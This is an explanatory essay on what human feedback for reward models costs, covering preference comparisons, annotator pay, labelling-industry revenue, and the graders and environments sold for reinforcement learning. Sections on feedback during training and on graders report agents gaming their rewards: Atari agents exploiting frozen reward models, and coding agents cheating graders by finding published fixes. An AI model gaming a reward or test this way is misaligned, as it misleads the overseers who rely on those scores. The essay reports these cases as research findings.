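# The cost per task of human feedback for reward models

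## What people are paid to do when a reward is learned

A reward model is a neural network that predicts which behaviour people prefer. Developers use one to train an AI system, called the agent, for work whose quality nobody can compute directly. The agent attempts the work, the reward model scores each attempt, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the agent by trial and error so that its later attempts score higher. The reward model itself learns from the judgements of paid workers, called annotators. The total cost of their judgements depends on the price of each one, how many a usable reward model needs, and how many kinds of work need their own reward model, which could be anywhere from one to thousands.

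### Work without a scoring rule

An Atari game has points and a board game has a winner, which is why reinforcement learning researchers spent so long on games. Most work that people pay for has no built-in score. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) gives ordering food, answering emails, software engineering and running a business as examples of tasks whose objective exists only in the intentions of the person who wants the work done. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) uses the example of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. A programmer would have to express "clean" as a function of the robot's sensor readings, and a robot trained on a simple approximation will often score well while leaving the table dirty.

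Researchers have long scored summaries automatically with ROUGE, which measures how many words and phrases a summary shares with a reference summary written by a person. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) call ROUGE a rough proxy for quality. They wanted summaries that faithfully convey a post to someone who cannot read it, and there is no formula for that. But a person who has read the post can usually say which of two summaries does it better. When the team optimised summaries against a reward model trained on such judgements, human judges preferred the results to summaries optimised for ROUGE.

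The approach therefore assumes that judging work is easier than doing it. Leike and colleagues state this assumption openly and base it on intuition. They note that checking the answer to a yes-or-no question can take as much knowledge as giving it, but argue that checking becomes easier than answering again when the answer must include an explanation. The assumption matters a good deal for the cost of feedback, because if an annotator needs an hour to judge an hour's work, comparisons lose most of their price advantage over having the annotator do the work.

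### From comparisons to a reward

Christiano and colleagues trained simulated robots and players of Atari games while hiding the true score from them. Their procedure has three parts, which run at the same time:

1. The agent acts, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it towards behaviour for which the reward model predicts a high reward.
2. Software picks pairs of short clips of this behaviour, one to two seconds each, and shows them to an annotator. The annotator marks one clip as better, marks the two as equal, or declares them impossible to compare, in which case the pair drops out.
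3. A training program refits the reward model to all the comparisons collected so far.

The reward model reduces the amount of human feedback needed. An agent of this sort needs hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and paying a person to watch all of it would be too expensive. In these experiments, people gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions and the reward model scored the rest. Collecting comparisons throughout training, rather than only at the start, also kept the agent from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward, so people may need to be paid for comparisons during training as well as before it.

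To turn choices into scores, the method borrows a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Let r(A) and r(B) be the scores that the reward model gives to outputs A and B. The predicted probability that a person prefers A is

P(A over B) = exp r(A) / [exp r(A) + exp r(B)]

Suppose A scores 2 and B scores 1. Then exp 2 is about 7.39 and exp 1 about 2.72, so the formula gives a probability of 7.39 / 10.11, or 73%, that the annotator chooses A. If the annotator chooses A, the penalty for the network is the negative logarithm of 0.73, about 0.31. If the annotator chooses B, it is the negative logarithm of 0.27, about 1.31. Fitting the reward model means adjusting the network to minimize the sum of these penalties over all comparisons. The probability depends only on the difference between the two scores, so scores of 102 and 101 would also give 73%. Similarly, the gap between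 two chess players' Elo ratings estimates the chance that one beats the other.

People also make mistakes, even on easy pairs, so Christiano and colleagues assumed that an annotator answers at random 10% of the time. This assumption lowers the prediction in the small case above from 73% to about 71%, and it caps predictions at 95% however large the gap in score.

With language models the procedure is much the same, except that annotators compare whole answers instead of clips. Stiennon and colleagues also trained their agent to maximise the reward model's score minus a penalty that grows as the agent's answers become less probable under the original model. Without this penalty, the agent could drift towards answers unlike anything the annotators had seen, where the reward model's scores are unreliable. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes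 some newer methods that skip the separate reward model and fit the agent directly to the preference pairs, which someone still has to supply.

### Where the question of cost comes from

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) includes a plan called narrow reward modelling with transparency tools. Developers choose a limited problem or domain and use human feedback to train a reward model and an agent together. The agent also learns to halt in situations too far from those it trained on, where it could behave perversely. People inspect both the reward model and the agent with transparency tools, software that helps them understand what a network is computing, so that they can correct or discard a system that looks dangerous.

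Hubinger asked four questions about every plan. Two concern safety: whether people would want a system to pursue the training objective, and whether the trained system does pursue it. The third, performance competitiveness, is whether the finished system would do the work people want from advanced AI, which for narrow systems depends on how far they can substitute for general ones. The fourth, training competitiveness, is whether a team with a reasonable lead over its rivals could use the training procedure without losing that lead.

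Hubinger thought the training competitiveness of narrow reward modelling depended on how efficiently, in computing and in data, it could train systems for "poorly-defined tasks", compared with alternatives such as imitating people. He was quite uncertain which approach would win. One major advantage he saw in reward modelling is that it requires only feedback, not demonstrations, and feedback may be both more reliable and easier to get. His discussion gives no prices, so it doesn't establish whether the feedback for one task costs hundreds of dollars or millions.

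### Comparisons, demonstrations and graders

A demonstration is a person's example of the work done well, which the agent imitates. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used demonstrations and then comparisons to make InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI. About 40 contractors first wrote example answers for a dataset of some 13,000 prompts, which also included prompts from users. They then ranked the model's answers to prompts from a second set of 33,000, and those rankings trained the reward model. The last stage, reinforcement learning, ran on 31,000 further prompts and needed no human labels. An annotator has to be able to do the work to write a good answer, but only has to recognise good work to rank answers.

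Annotators can also rate a single output, say from 1 to 5. In *Lecture 8* of his course on training language models after pretraining, Lambert reports that almost everyone still trains on pairs, reduced to one chosen and one rejected answer, and keeps ratings as supplementary information.

A grader is a different product that scores attempts at one training problem, meaning one prompt with its own means of checking. In mathematics it can compare the answer with a known one, and in programming it can run tests on the code. This removes the need for a reward model, but only in some fields. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) points out that such checking is useful only where a verifiable right answer exists.

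Elsewhere, developers increasingly use a rubric, a written marking scheme that a language model applies. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives each criterion a weight and computes the reward as the weight of the criteria an answer meets divided by the total weight. The weights are 1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one and 0.3 for an optional one. An answer that meets one essential and one optional criterion but misses an important one would score 1.3 / 2.0, or 0.65. An automatic check of a mathematical answer is equivalent to a rubric with one criterion.

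By 2026 this had become a large line of research. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces a shift across the field from single overall scores to explicit criteria that an evaluator can check one at a time. This shift changes what people are paid to do. Unlike an annotator who compares outputs, someone who writes a rubric has to put into words what makes one output better than another, usually before seeing any attempt. A language model can do some of this writing. Gunjal and colleagues had models draft rubrics from reference answers, and in a test on medical conversations the resulting agent scored 35.9%, against 34.8% with rubrics written by people. Without the reference answers, the score fell to 32.0%. At least in that experiment, then, the expert's contribution had moved from the rubric to the reference answer.

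### Three things called a "task"

Prices "per task" are hard to compare because the word has at least three meanings in the trade.

A task can mean one item of labelling. Ouyang and colleagues use "labeling task" for a single prompt with the answers an annotator has to rank. The closest thing to a price for a task of this size is $100 per human-labelled data point, from Zhu and Kang's blog post *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*. They assumed this figure for an estimate and did not measure it.

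Companies that build material for reinforcement learning use "task" to mean something larger, a single training problem. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for a newsletter of the research organisation Epoch AI, were told that each task usually costs $200 to $2,000 and, in rare cases, $20,000. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, argued that a laboratory should not spend much less than about $500 per task, and predicted that this figure would reach a few thousand dollars within a year. Their company, Mechanize, builds such tasks, so it has a financial interest in how much laboratories spend. Barber and Denain warn that the industry has not standardised its terms, and that even the distinction between a "task" and the software environment around it is unclear.

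In research on reward modelling, by contrast, a task is a whole kind of work with its own standard of success, such as summarising posts, playing one Atari game or reviewing leases. Hubinger also uses the word this way, and this is the sense that matters for his question. It is best to reserve "task" for this sense and to call the smaller units "training problems" and "comparisons".

"Cost per task" can mean the cost of one training problem or the cost of teaching a system a whole kind of work. If a developer trains an agent to review leases on 1,000 problems at $500 each, they cost $500,000 in total. A reader who took "$500 per task" as the price of teaching the agent to review leases would underestimate it by a factor of a thousand.

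### The cost equation

For a task whose reward comes from comparisons, the human cost has a simple form:

cost = S + n·k·t·w·(1 + m)

S is the setup cost, which covers writing instructions, building the interface, and finding and training annotators. n is the number of different comparisons, and k is the number of people who judge each one. Each judgement takes t hours at an hourly pay of w. m is the overhead, the fraction added for management, quality checks and the margin of the firm that supplies the annotators.

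In a hypothetical example, a developer wants 2,000 comparisons, each judged by 2 people, and allows 3 minutes per judgement. That makes 4,000 judgements, or 200 hours of work. At $30 an hour, pay comes to $6,000, and 40% overhead brings the total to $8,400, excluding set-up costs.

A developer may want more than one person to judge each comparison (k > 1) because people disagree. Ouyang and colleagues found that their annotators agreed about 73% of the time, as did even the researchers in the summarising work. Adding a second judge to every comparison doubles the variable cost, and the same money could instead buy twice as many comparisons with one judge each.

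It is also hard to count n. Ouyang and colleagues asked annotators to rank between four and nine answers at once, and a ranking of nine contains 36 pairs, against 6 for a ranking of four. If a ranking of nine took 18 minutes (again an invented figure), t would fall to half a minute per comparison. But the pairs within one ranking are strongly correlated. When the researchers shuffled them into the dataset as separate examples, a single pass was enough for the reward model to overfit, meaning that it learned peculiarities of the training examples. Thirty-six pairs from one ranking are probably worth much less than 36 pairs from 36 prompts, and a low price per comparison may partly reflect this.

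Set-up can also cost far more than the rest of the work. Lambert describes a typical contract for human data of about $500,000, in which the buyer and supplier narrow down goals and methods during the early batches and throw much of that work away. The cost of the discarded batches is part of S. If S is $20,000, an invented figure, the example above costs $28,400, and halving the number of comparisons saves only $4,200. A developer who collects feedback separately for many small tasks pays S each time unless the tasks can share instructions, annotators or software.

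Hubinger's full proposal would cost more than the equation shows, because people would also have to use transparency tools to inspect the reward model and the agent. The equation also leaves out the cost of computing.

The variable cost is a product of several factors, so errors in those factors multiply. With the same 2,000 comparisons, two judges and 40% overhead, using specialists who are paid $150 an hour and take 30 minutes over each judgement would raise the bill before set-up from $8,400 to $420,000.

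## The view that feedback for a single task is cheap

Researchers who consider feedback cheap can point to the experiments that first made reward modelling work with modern neural networks. In those experiments, Christiano and colleagues estimated that the human labour for one Atari game cost about $36, and the labour for their simulated robots cost less.

### An hour for a robot, five hours for a game

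The robot experiments covered eight tasks in a physics simulator, such as making a one-legged hopper travel to the right or keeping a pendulum upright. For most of them, contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm read a one- or two-sentence description of the task and then chose between pairs of clips. Each answer took 3 to 5 seconds on average, so the 700 comparisons used for each task took about 35 to 60 minutes. The resulting agents performed nearly as well as agents trained on the true score.

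As a benchmark, the team also wrote a program that read the hidden score and always chose the clip that earned more. With 1,400 of these perfect comparisons, agents did slightly better than with the true score. The team attributes this to the learned reward also being higher for behaviour that usually leads to a high score, which gives the agent useful signals earlier.

Atari games took more work. The team used 5,500 human comparisons, or about five hours of labour, for each of seven games. Most agents improved a great deal, but in Space Invaders and Breakout, the agent never matched ordinary reinforcement learning, even with perfect comparisons. In Enduro, a racing game, the agent trained on human feedback did better than ordinary reinforcement learning. An agent that drives at random seldom passes another car, so it learns little from the game's score, whereas annotators tended to reward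 any progress towards passing one.

The most persuasive demonstrations involved behaviours for which nobody had a scoring rule. The hopper learned to do repeated backflips, landing upright each time, from 900 comparisons made in less than an hour. Another robot learned to run on one leg from 800 comparisons, and an Enduro agent learned to stay level with other cars from about 1,300. The researchers gave this feedback themselves, so a new contractor might take longer. But they reused the settings from their earlier experiments, so each new behaviour required little more than another hour or so of judging, and S in the cost equation was close to zero for each additional task.

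Clip length also kept the price down. With very short clips, annotators spent most of their time working out what they were looking at. With longer ones, the time needed grew roughly in proportion to clip length. The team looked for the shortest clip in that proportional range. Single frames would have been only slightly quicker to judge, and the team would have needed many more comparisons to get the same result.

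### Why fewer comparisons would have saved little

The $36 figure comes from a footnote and assumes that about 5,000 comparisons take roughly five hours of labour, paid at the US minimum wage. That is 0.7 cents per comparison. Training took about a day on a machine with one graphics processor, rented for $700 a month, so computing cost about $25.

The total was therefore about $61. A method that needed a tenth of the comparisons would have cut the labour to $3.60 and the total to about $29. Another tenfold reduction would have saved about $3 more. This is why Christiano and colleagues thought that work on reducing the number of comparisons was already reaching diminishing returns.

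The estimate covers only wages, leaving out the time spent writing instructions and scheduling contractors, the five minutes each contractor first spent playing the game, and any failed runs. At the $30 an hour and 40% overhead of the earlier example, five hours of labour would cost $210. That is more than eight times the computing bill, so the argument about diminishing returns depends on paying the minimum wage. Feedback for one such task would still be cheap at the higher rate, because $210 is a trivial sum for a company that trains AI systems.

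### Judging and demonstrating

The assumption that judging work is easier than doing it also supports this view. Hubinger calls it a "standard maxim" and thinks it suggests that a person's approval should teach an agent more than a simple measure of how far its output is from a human example. He doesn't treat this as settled, because a powerful language model that measured the distance might also provide a rich signal, and an agent trained for approval might learn to produce ideas that convince people at first but turn out to be useless.

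The maxim clearly applies when nobody can demonstrate the behaviour. A person would struggle to steer a robot through a backflip if it has many joints and a body unlike a human's, but can recognise a good backflip at a glance. Training on human judgements also lets an agent surpass its teacher, which pure imitation cannot do by much.

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, combined demonstrations with comparisons. For each of nine games, an expert game tester recorded between three and nine episodes of play. At 15 steps a second, the recordings run from about 12 minutes for Breakout to 84 minutes for Q\*bert. The agent first learned to imitate this play and then trained on a reward model fitted to comparisons. The researchers tried four budgets, from 1,133 to 6,800 comparisons, which would take between an hour and a half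 and nine hours at the 750 an hour they assumed. In most runs a program supplied perfect comparisons, and people gave feedback only at the two largest budgets, 3,400 and 6,800.

About 1,000 comparisons were enough to beat pure imitation in seven of the nine games. In Pong, the expert lost by 8 points on average, while the best-supported agents won by 19. In Enduro, those agents scored about 1,200, compared with the expert's 641. Demonstrations from a bad player can evidently still help train a good agent if the comparisons are sound.

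But the same experiments count against relying on judgements alone. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where rewards are rare, comparisons without demonstrations produced no progress, because random exploration gave annotators few clips worth preferring. A choice between two clips also conveys at most one bit, so Ibarz and colleagues estimated that an annotator provides a few hundred bits per hour, while an hour of recorded play contains 54,000 actions. Adding demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance. A single comparison is easier to give than a demonstration, but the way to train an agent with the least human time often included an hour or less of demonstration.

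Hubinger's proposal allows for this. He suggests that methods which infer a reward from demonstrations could supply a better first reward model, which feedback would then refine. Ibarz and colleagues tried something similar. They paired early clips of the agent with clips of the expert and automatically marked the expert's as better, which added two comparisons for each early human one without extra human labour. The added comparisons helped in the games where exploration was hard but hurt performance in Breakout, where the expert had played poorly.

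### What human judges got wrong

Real annotators were less reliable than the program that read the score. On the robot tasks, Christiano and colleagues found that human comparisons ranged from half as efficient as the program's perfect comparisons to equally efficient. On most Atari games, human comparisons did about as well as perfect ones or slightly worse, and they often matched the results of 40% fewer perfect comparisons. These ratios are rough because the team did only one run per task with human feedback, but averaged three or five runs with the program.

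Inefficiency on this scale hardly affects the price. If human comparisons are half as good, a developer can collect 1,400 instead of 700. Collecting 1,400 takes about an hour and a half and costs $11 at the minimum wage.

The game Q\*bert is a more serious case, because with human feedback the agent never got past the first level. With perfect comparisons it eventually did nearly as well as ordinary reinforcement learning, so the problem was the human judgements. The researchers suspected that short clips of the game are confusing, in which case buying more of the same judgements might not have helped much. In the later experiments, which added demonstrations, human and perfect comparisons gave similar results on Q\*bert.

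Ibarz and colleagues identified two problems with their annotators' feedback. First, annotators mislabelled between 5% and 10% of the pairs. When the researchers introduced errors into perfect comparisons at these rates, the agent's performance fell little in most games but badly in Montezuma's Revenge. Second, annotators wanted something different from what the games' designers wanted. In Pong and Breakout they favoured hitting the ball over scoring, so the agent sometimes dropped the ball to get an easy hit on the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge they punished deaths, which the true score ignores, and the agent became passive. Better instructions might prevent some of this at little cost, but only if somebody notices the misunderstanding.

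A comparison also doesn't measure how much better one clip is than the other. An annotator gives the same answer whether the clips' rewards are 10 and 11 or 10 and 100. In Seaquest, the player rescues divers and must surface to deliver them. The agent never learned to surface, partly because the comparisons did not show how much more a full load of divers was worth than shooting enemies. It scored about 500, while a similar agent with access to the true reward scored 12,400. The comparisons in that run were perfect, so careless annotators did not cause the shortfall.

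### Paying for feedback throughout training

Agents did poorly when Christiano and colleagues gathered all the comparisons at the start of training, though this would be more convenient than gathering them throughout. As an agent improves, it reaches situations that the early clips never showed, where the reward model's predictions are unreliable. One Pong agent learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and repeated the same volley indefinitely. A program, not a person, made the comparisons in this test, so human error cannot explain the result.

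In a harsher version of the test, Ibarz and colleagues froze reward models from successful runs and trained new agents on them from scratch. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents found loopholes that raised their predicted reward while their game scores collapsed. The researchers saw persistent exploitation of this kind only when the feedback had stopped, because active annotators could mark down each new trick as it appeared.

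Because feedback has to continue during training, the work is more awkward to buy than the number of hours suggests. Annotators in these experiments labelled a batch about every six hours, or about every 12 of the 500 rounds of training. At that pace, a full run spreads nine hours of judging over about 42 sittings in ten days. A developer who trains a new agent on the finished reward model may also have to pay for more comparisons.

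Some newer methods avoid the problem by restricting the agent. *PAWS* (Taranovic, Celik and colleagues, 2026) trains simulated robots on comparisons collected beforehand. The agent imitates recorded segments of behaviour, each weighted in proportion to exp(A/λ), where A is the segment's learned score. If λ is 1, a segment that scores one point higher gets about 2.7 times the weight. A large λ makes the weights nearly equal, so the agent copies bad behaviour along with good, while a small λ means it learns from only a few segments. The method also limits how far the reweighted behaviour may depart from the recorded data. This should remove much of the opportunity to exploit the reward model, but it makes the agent depend on the quality of the recordings.

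### Robot tasks in 2025 and 2026

Recent work on robots still uses few comparisons. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) reports an experiment in which five volunteers gave 400 comparisons in total to teach a simulated robot to open a window. An older method, PEBBLE, performed poorly with so little feedback. The paper's method succeeded because it started from a rough heuristic reward, which the comparisons then corrected. The volunteers also had the help of a numerical reward shown above each clip.

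In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) worked with a real robot arm on four tasks: folding shorts, putting toast on a plate, laying a table, and placing a cube in a chosen bowl. For each task, they collected judgments on between 239 and 325 pairs of attempts. Annotators watched both attempts in full and compared them separately on several criteria, such as speed, smoothness or damage.

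Other researchers have people correct the robot directly. In *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), the robot started from 20 demonstrations per task, and a person intervened while it trained. Training took an average of 63 minutes per task across five tasks. On the hardest, an assembly task, the robot reached a success rate of 62.5% after 122 minutes, compared with 10% after 140 minutes for the leading earlier method.

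| Source | Task | Human input for one task |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | Simulated robot | 700 comparisons |
| Christiano and colleagues | Atari game | 5,500 comparisons |
| Ibarz and colleagues | Atari game | 3,400 or 6,800 comparisons; 3–9 recorded episodes |
| *Residual Reward Models* | Simulated robot | 400 comparisons; a heuristic starting reward |
| Torne and colleagues | Real robot arm | 239–325 pairs, each judged on several criteria; up to 148 demonstrations |
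| *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* | Real robot | 20 demonstrations; corrections during training |

The number of comparisons has fallen since 2017, but the robots now get much of their information from other sources. Torne and colleagues started with a reward model and an agent that other developers had trained on large amounts of data. They also had at least 100 demonstrations for three of their four tasks, and each task took between 128 and 400 attempts on the physical robot to learn. Preparing those attempts may well have taken more human time than judging them. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) explains that demonstrations can also yield labels with little extra annotation, because later frames usually show more progress than earlier ones. Some developers play videos backwards to give the reward model examples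 of failure, but the survey points out that real failures, such as dropping an object, happen forwards in time.

Asking annotators which of two clips is better, as in 2017, works less well on these longer tasks. If one robot picks up the toast with its gripper, which is unhygienic, and another uses the spatula but drops the toast, there is no obvious answer, and different annotators will choose differently. For comparison, Torne and colleagues trained agents on 800 to 1,625 single overall preferences per task. These agents succeeded 34% of the time on average, against 31% for plain imitation, a difference within the margin of error. On the toast task they succeeded 10% of the time, compared with 70% for agents trained on judgements of separate criteria. The exact gap is uncertain because the team was testing its own method, with 20 trials per task. In one of the team's simulated tasks, overall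 preferences did nearly as well as separate criteria.

The team found that asking for several judgements per pair was also about 1.85 times faster per label, since the annotator watches the videos only once. For the shorts task, gathering an equal number of overall preferences would have been "prohibitively costly", so they collected only 1,336. The annotators' standards also rose as the robot improved. At first they judged whether it made a fold at all, and later whether the cloth had wrinkles, which is another reason to expect feedback to continue during training.

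Each judgement now takes minutes instead of seconds. In *ARM* (2026), five annotators marked whether a robot was making progress, standing still or going backwards, at a rate of 250 samples per eight-hour shift, or about two minutes per sample. The older procedure, marking the exact boundaries between subtasks, took nearly five minutes per sample. In *Grana* (2026), 12 annotators tracked progress through long robot tasks. Giving numerical scores took 2.6 minutes per minute of video, and reviewers accepted 76% of the results. Marking subtasks and the quality of actions instead took 1.5 minutes per minute of video, and reviewers accepted 90%.

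Feedback now takes longer because someone must watch more behaviour before the difference between good and bad work shows, not because people have become slower at judging it. The contractors in 2017 spent 3 to 5 seconds on two clips of about 1.5 seconds each, or 1 to 1.7 minutes per minute of video. As a rough illustration, if a task needed 300 pairs of one-minute videos and annotators kept to the 2017 pace, the work would take 10 to 17 hours and cost $420 to $710 at $30 an hour plus 40% overhead. That is many times $36, but still cheap. The view holds up well for short physical tasks that an untrained person can judge by watching.

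This view does not extend easily to work that takes knowledge to assess. *OSReward* (2026) describes labelling recorded runs of AI agents operating computers. Its six annotators were computer science graduate students who had first tried out the software themselves. Three of them independently judged each run and wrote down their reasons, and experienced researchers settled disagreements. The work took roughly 800 hours and produced a test set covering several platforms. Accuracy matters more in a test set than in ordinary training data, so this figure is not an estimate of the time needed to teach one task. But a contractor given a two-sentence description and a pair of arrow keys could not have done the work, and people who can do it usually cost far more than the minimum wage.

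## The view that human work is the larger cost of training

Graduate students who spend 800 hours labelling recordings are doing work that AI developers now buy in bulk. Zhu and Kang argue that developers spend more on such human data than on the computing that trains their models. Their estimate covers the whole industry rather than a single task, but it bears on Hubinger's question because, if people are the main expense, cheaper chips will do little to lower the price of many separate reward models.

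### Labelling revenue against training runs

Zhu and Kang added up estimates of the 2024 revenue of major data-labelling companies, including Scale AI, Surge AI, Mercor and Labelbox. They compared the total with the publicly reported computing costs of leading models released that year: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Mistral Large, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 2. Labelling revenue was about 3.1 times the computing costs.

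Zhu and Kang also compared data and computing costs for two individual models, assuming a price of $100 per training example. MiniMax-M1, a reasoning model from a Chinese developer, used about $500,000 of computing and about 140,000 examples. The examples would cost $14 million, or 28 times as much as the computing. SkyRL-SQL, a model that turns questions into database queries, used $360 of computing and 600 examples, which would cost $60,000, or about 167 times as much. Zhu and Kang point out that even at $10 per example, data would cost about 3 times as much as computing for MiniMax-M1 and 17 times as much for SkyRL-SQL.

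The result in both cases depends mostly on the assumed price of $100 per example. MiniMax did not publish what it paid for data, and the assumed price applies only if a person, rather than another model, labels each example. Labelling and compute would cost the same at $3.57 per example for MiniMax-M1 and 60 cents for SkyRL-SQL. Experts charge more than that, but simple judgements can cost much less. At the 0.7 cents that Christiano and colleagues estimated for an Atari comparison, 140,000 labels would cost about $1,000.

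MiniMax's accounts, which it had to publish when it went public in January 2026, allow a better check. Epoch AI calculated from them that the company spent $142 million on research and development computing in the first nine months of 2025, $48 million on staff, and $86 million on everything that was neither staff nor computing. The $86 million includes any data bought from outside suppliers, along with marketing and other purchases. Even if all of the staff and other spending had gone to human data, the total would be $134 million, less than the company spent on research computing. Z.ai, another Chinese developer, spent $183 million on research computing in the first half of 2025 and $120 million on staff and other purchases combined.

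Another weakness of the 3.1 ratio is that it compares a full year of labelling revenue with only the last step in making each model. Before that step, developers run experiments, generate synthetic data and train models that they never release. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* estimates that final runs took 9.6% of research computing at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. Multiplying each share by 3.1 puts the cost of human data at 30% of the cost of research computing with OpenAI's share, 38% with Z.ai's and 70% with MiniMax's. Human data would be the larger cost only if final runs took more than about 32% of research computing. The conversion is rough, because three companies don't represent the industry and Epoch's shares have wide margins of error.

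Absolute figures lead to the same result. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024. Surge took in about $1.2 billion that year, according to *Forbes* figures repeated in Z Finance's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026), an account of China's market for training data. Estimates for Scale range from about $870 million, a Bloomberg figure quoted by Zhu and Kang, to more than $1.4 billion, in Kourabi and Patel's *RL Environments and RL for Science* (2026). Even on the higher estimate, the two main suppliers together took in from all their customers about half of what OpenAI alone spent on research computing.

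Zhu and Kang also report that labelling costs grew by a factor of 88 between 2023 and 2024, while computing costs grew by a factor of 1.3. They warn that the rise in labelling costs was largely due to Mercor, which grew from an annual rate of $1 million to $100 million, and that such growth won't continue. The factor of 88 can hardly describe labelling costs as a whole, because it would mean that companies with at least $2 billion of combined revenue in 2024 earned only about $24 million together in 2023.

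### How much of the revenue reaches people

Labelling companies keep part of what developers pay them. Mercor pays contractors about two-thirds of its revenue, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a summary of The Information's report on the company's finances. Mercor's gross margin was about 27% in 2025 and rose to 33% in the second quarter of 2026. The margin can be far higher on data that a company sells more than once. Inc. Russia reports that micro1, a smaller competitor, earns a gross margin of 80–90% on ready-made datasets.

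Subcontracting can widen the gap further. Z Finance describes a 5 million yuan order that passed through several layers of subcontractors, leaving the people at the bottom with 1.5 to 3 yuan (about 20 to 45 US cents) per item. The first 5% of the items were carefully labelled and the other 95% were padding. Some Chinese buyers now test each supplier by training with and without its data, and permanently exclude those whose data makes no difference. Without such tests, spending on human data can be a poor measure of how much human judgement went into a model.

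### From comparisons to graders

Much of the revenue now comes from products other than comparisons. Scale AI's sales catalogue, *Off-the-Shelf Frontier Data*, lists recordings of professionals using office software, programming problems with automatic tests, and security exercises. It also lists environments, which are simulated software that an agent can act in, such as a made-up company's systems. In February 2026, Scale said that almost half of its new training-data projects involved reinforcement learning environments, according to Inc. Russia.

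Earlier chatbots relied heavily on paid ratings. *Feeding the machine* describes how Scale and later Surge supplied most of them, and how the work demanded more expertise as the chatbots improved. Judging medical advice, for example, takes medical training. By about 2025, people in the industry had begun to worry that progress would stall. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026) recounts that chatbots trained on ratings sounded clever but were still too unreliable for much real work. Programming was the exception, because models could practise against automatic tests. Developers therefore began paying professionals in other fields to write standards that could serve the same purpose as those tests.

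Mercor hired Katya, a former content marketer, to join several hundred people who invented requests that a user might make, wrote an ideal answer to each, and listed in detail what made the answer ideal. Each item took several hours, and other workers then reviewed it. Epoch AI notes that an average of five people contributed to each problem in GDPval, a test set that OpenAI built from the work of 44 occupations. Test problems probably get more care than training problems, but several people often share the work on a training problem too.

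A grader costs far more than a comparison, but it can score hundreds of attempts by one model and hundreds more by its successor, while a comparison covers only two outputs. If a problem costs $1,000 and a developer uses it for 320 attempts, the human work costs about $3 per attempt.

### What problems and environments cost

The best public price range is still the $200 to $2,000 per training problem that Barber and Denain gathered from interviews with people at companies that build environments, newer AI companies and leading laboratories. Prices occasionally reached $20,000 for especially complex software engineering. The interviewees gave these figures from memory, not from invoices, but buyers and sellers gave similar ones.

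The environment costs extra. Kourabi and Patel put a simple replica of a website at about $20,000 and say that OpenAI bought hundreds of them to train an agent that operates a browser. At that price, 300 replicas would cost $6 million. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned a price of about $300,000 for a faithful replica of a complex product such as Slack, the workplace messaging program. One replica may support hundreds of problems. With 300 problems per replica, the $20,000 replica adds about $67 to the cost of each problem and the $300,000 one adds $1,000. Developers can also reuse a replica for later models.

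Two founders independently told Barber and Denain that an exclusive deal costs roughly four to five times as much as one that lets the seller supply other laboratories. A problem that costs $500 in a non-exclusive deal could therefore cost $2,000 to $2,500 in an exclusive one. The $200 to $2,000 range doesn't separate the two kinds of deal, so some of the tenfold spread may reflect the terms of sale rather than the amount of work.

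Some problems need almost no new human work. SWE-rebench, which Kourabi and Patel describe, began with 450,000 proposed code changes from public repositories. Programs selected those that fixed a described fault and came with tests, and a language model wrote instructions for installing the software. A problem counted as valid only if at least one test failed before the fix and every test that had failed passed after it. About 21,000 problems qualified, fewer than 5% of the original changes. DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model on 24,667 coding problems from the same kind of source. At $500 each, they would have cost more than $12 million. Programmers had in effect already done the work for other reasons, which is seldom true of financial analysis or legal advice.

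### Why graders take many iterations

An agent can exploit mistakes in a grader just as it can exploit a flawed reward model. Barber and Denain's interviewees named resistance to such cheating as the most important sign of quality. An agent may search for a published solution or find the fix in a later version of the same code. Designers can't foresee every shortcut, so they have to let a strong model attempt the problem, read what it did, repair the grader and repeat the process.

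Mechanize describes this process in a guide for prospective employees. One engineer takes about a week to produce a typical problem. Thinking of the problem and writing the first version of the grader is usually the easy part, and most of the effort goes into later corrections. The engineer has to make these corrections one after another, and each can take a long time because current agents spend so long on a single attempt.

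Graders can also reject good work. Mechanize describes a grader that looked for a particular parameter name that the agent had no way of knowing. In another case, an agent submitted its solution to its own copy of the code and scored zero, because the instructions did not make clear where to submit it. Automatic tests are consistent, but they require the designer to specify many details in advance. A language model with a rubric can accept different solutions, but it may score the same work inconsistently. Mechanize's engineers usually combine the two.

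Even carefully checked problems may contain many faults. 硅星人Pro's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of programming problems, after it examined 138 of them and found serious faults in 59.4%. OpenAI had chosen problems that models often failed, so the rate for the whole set is probably lower.

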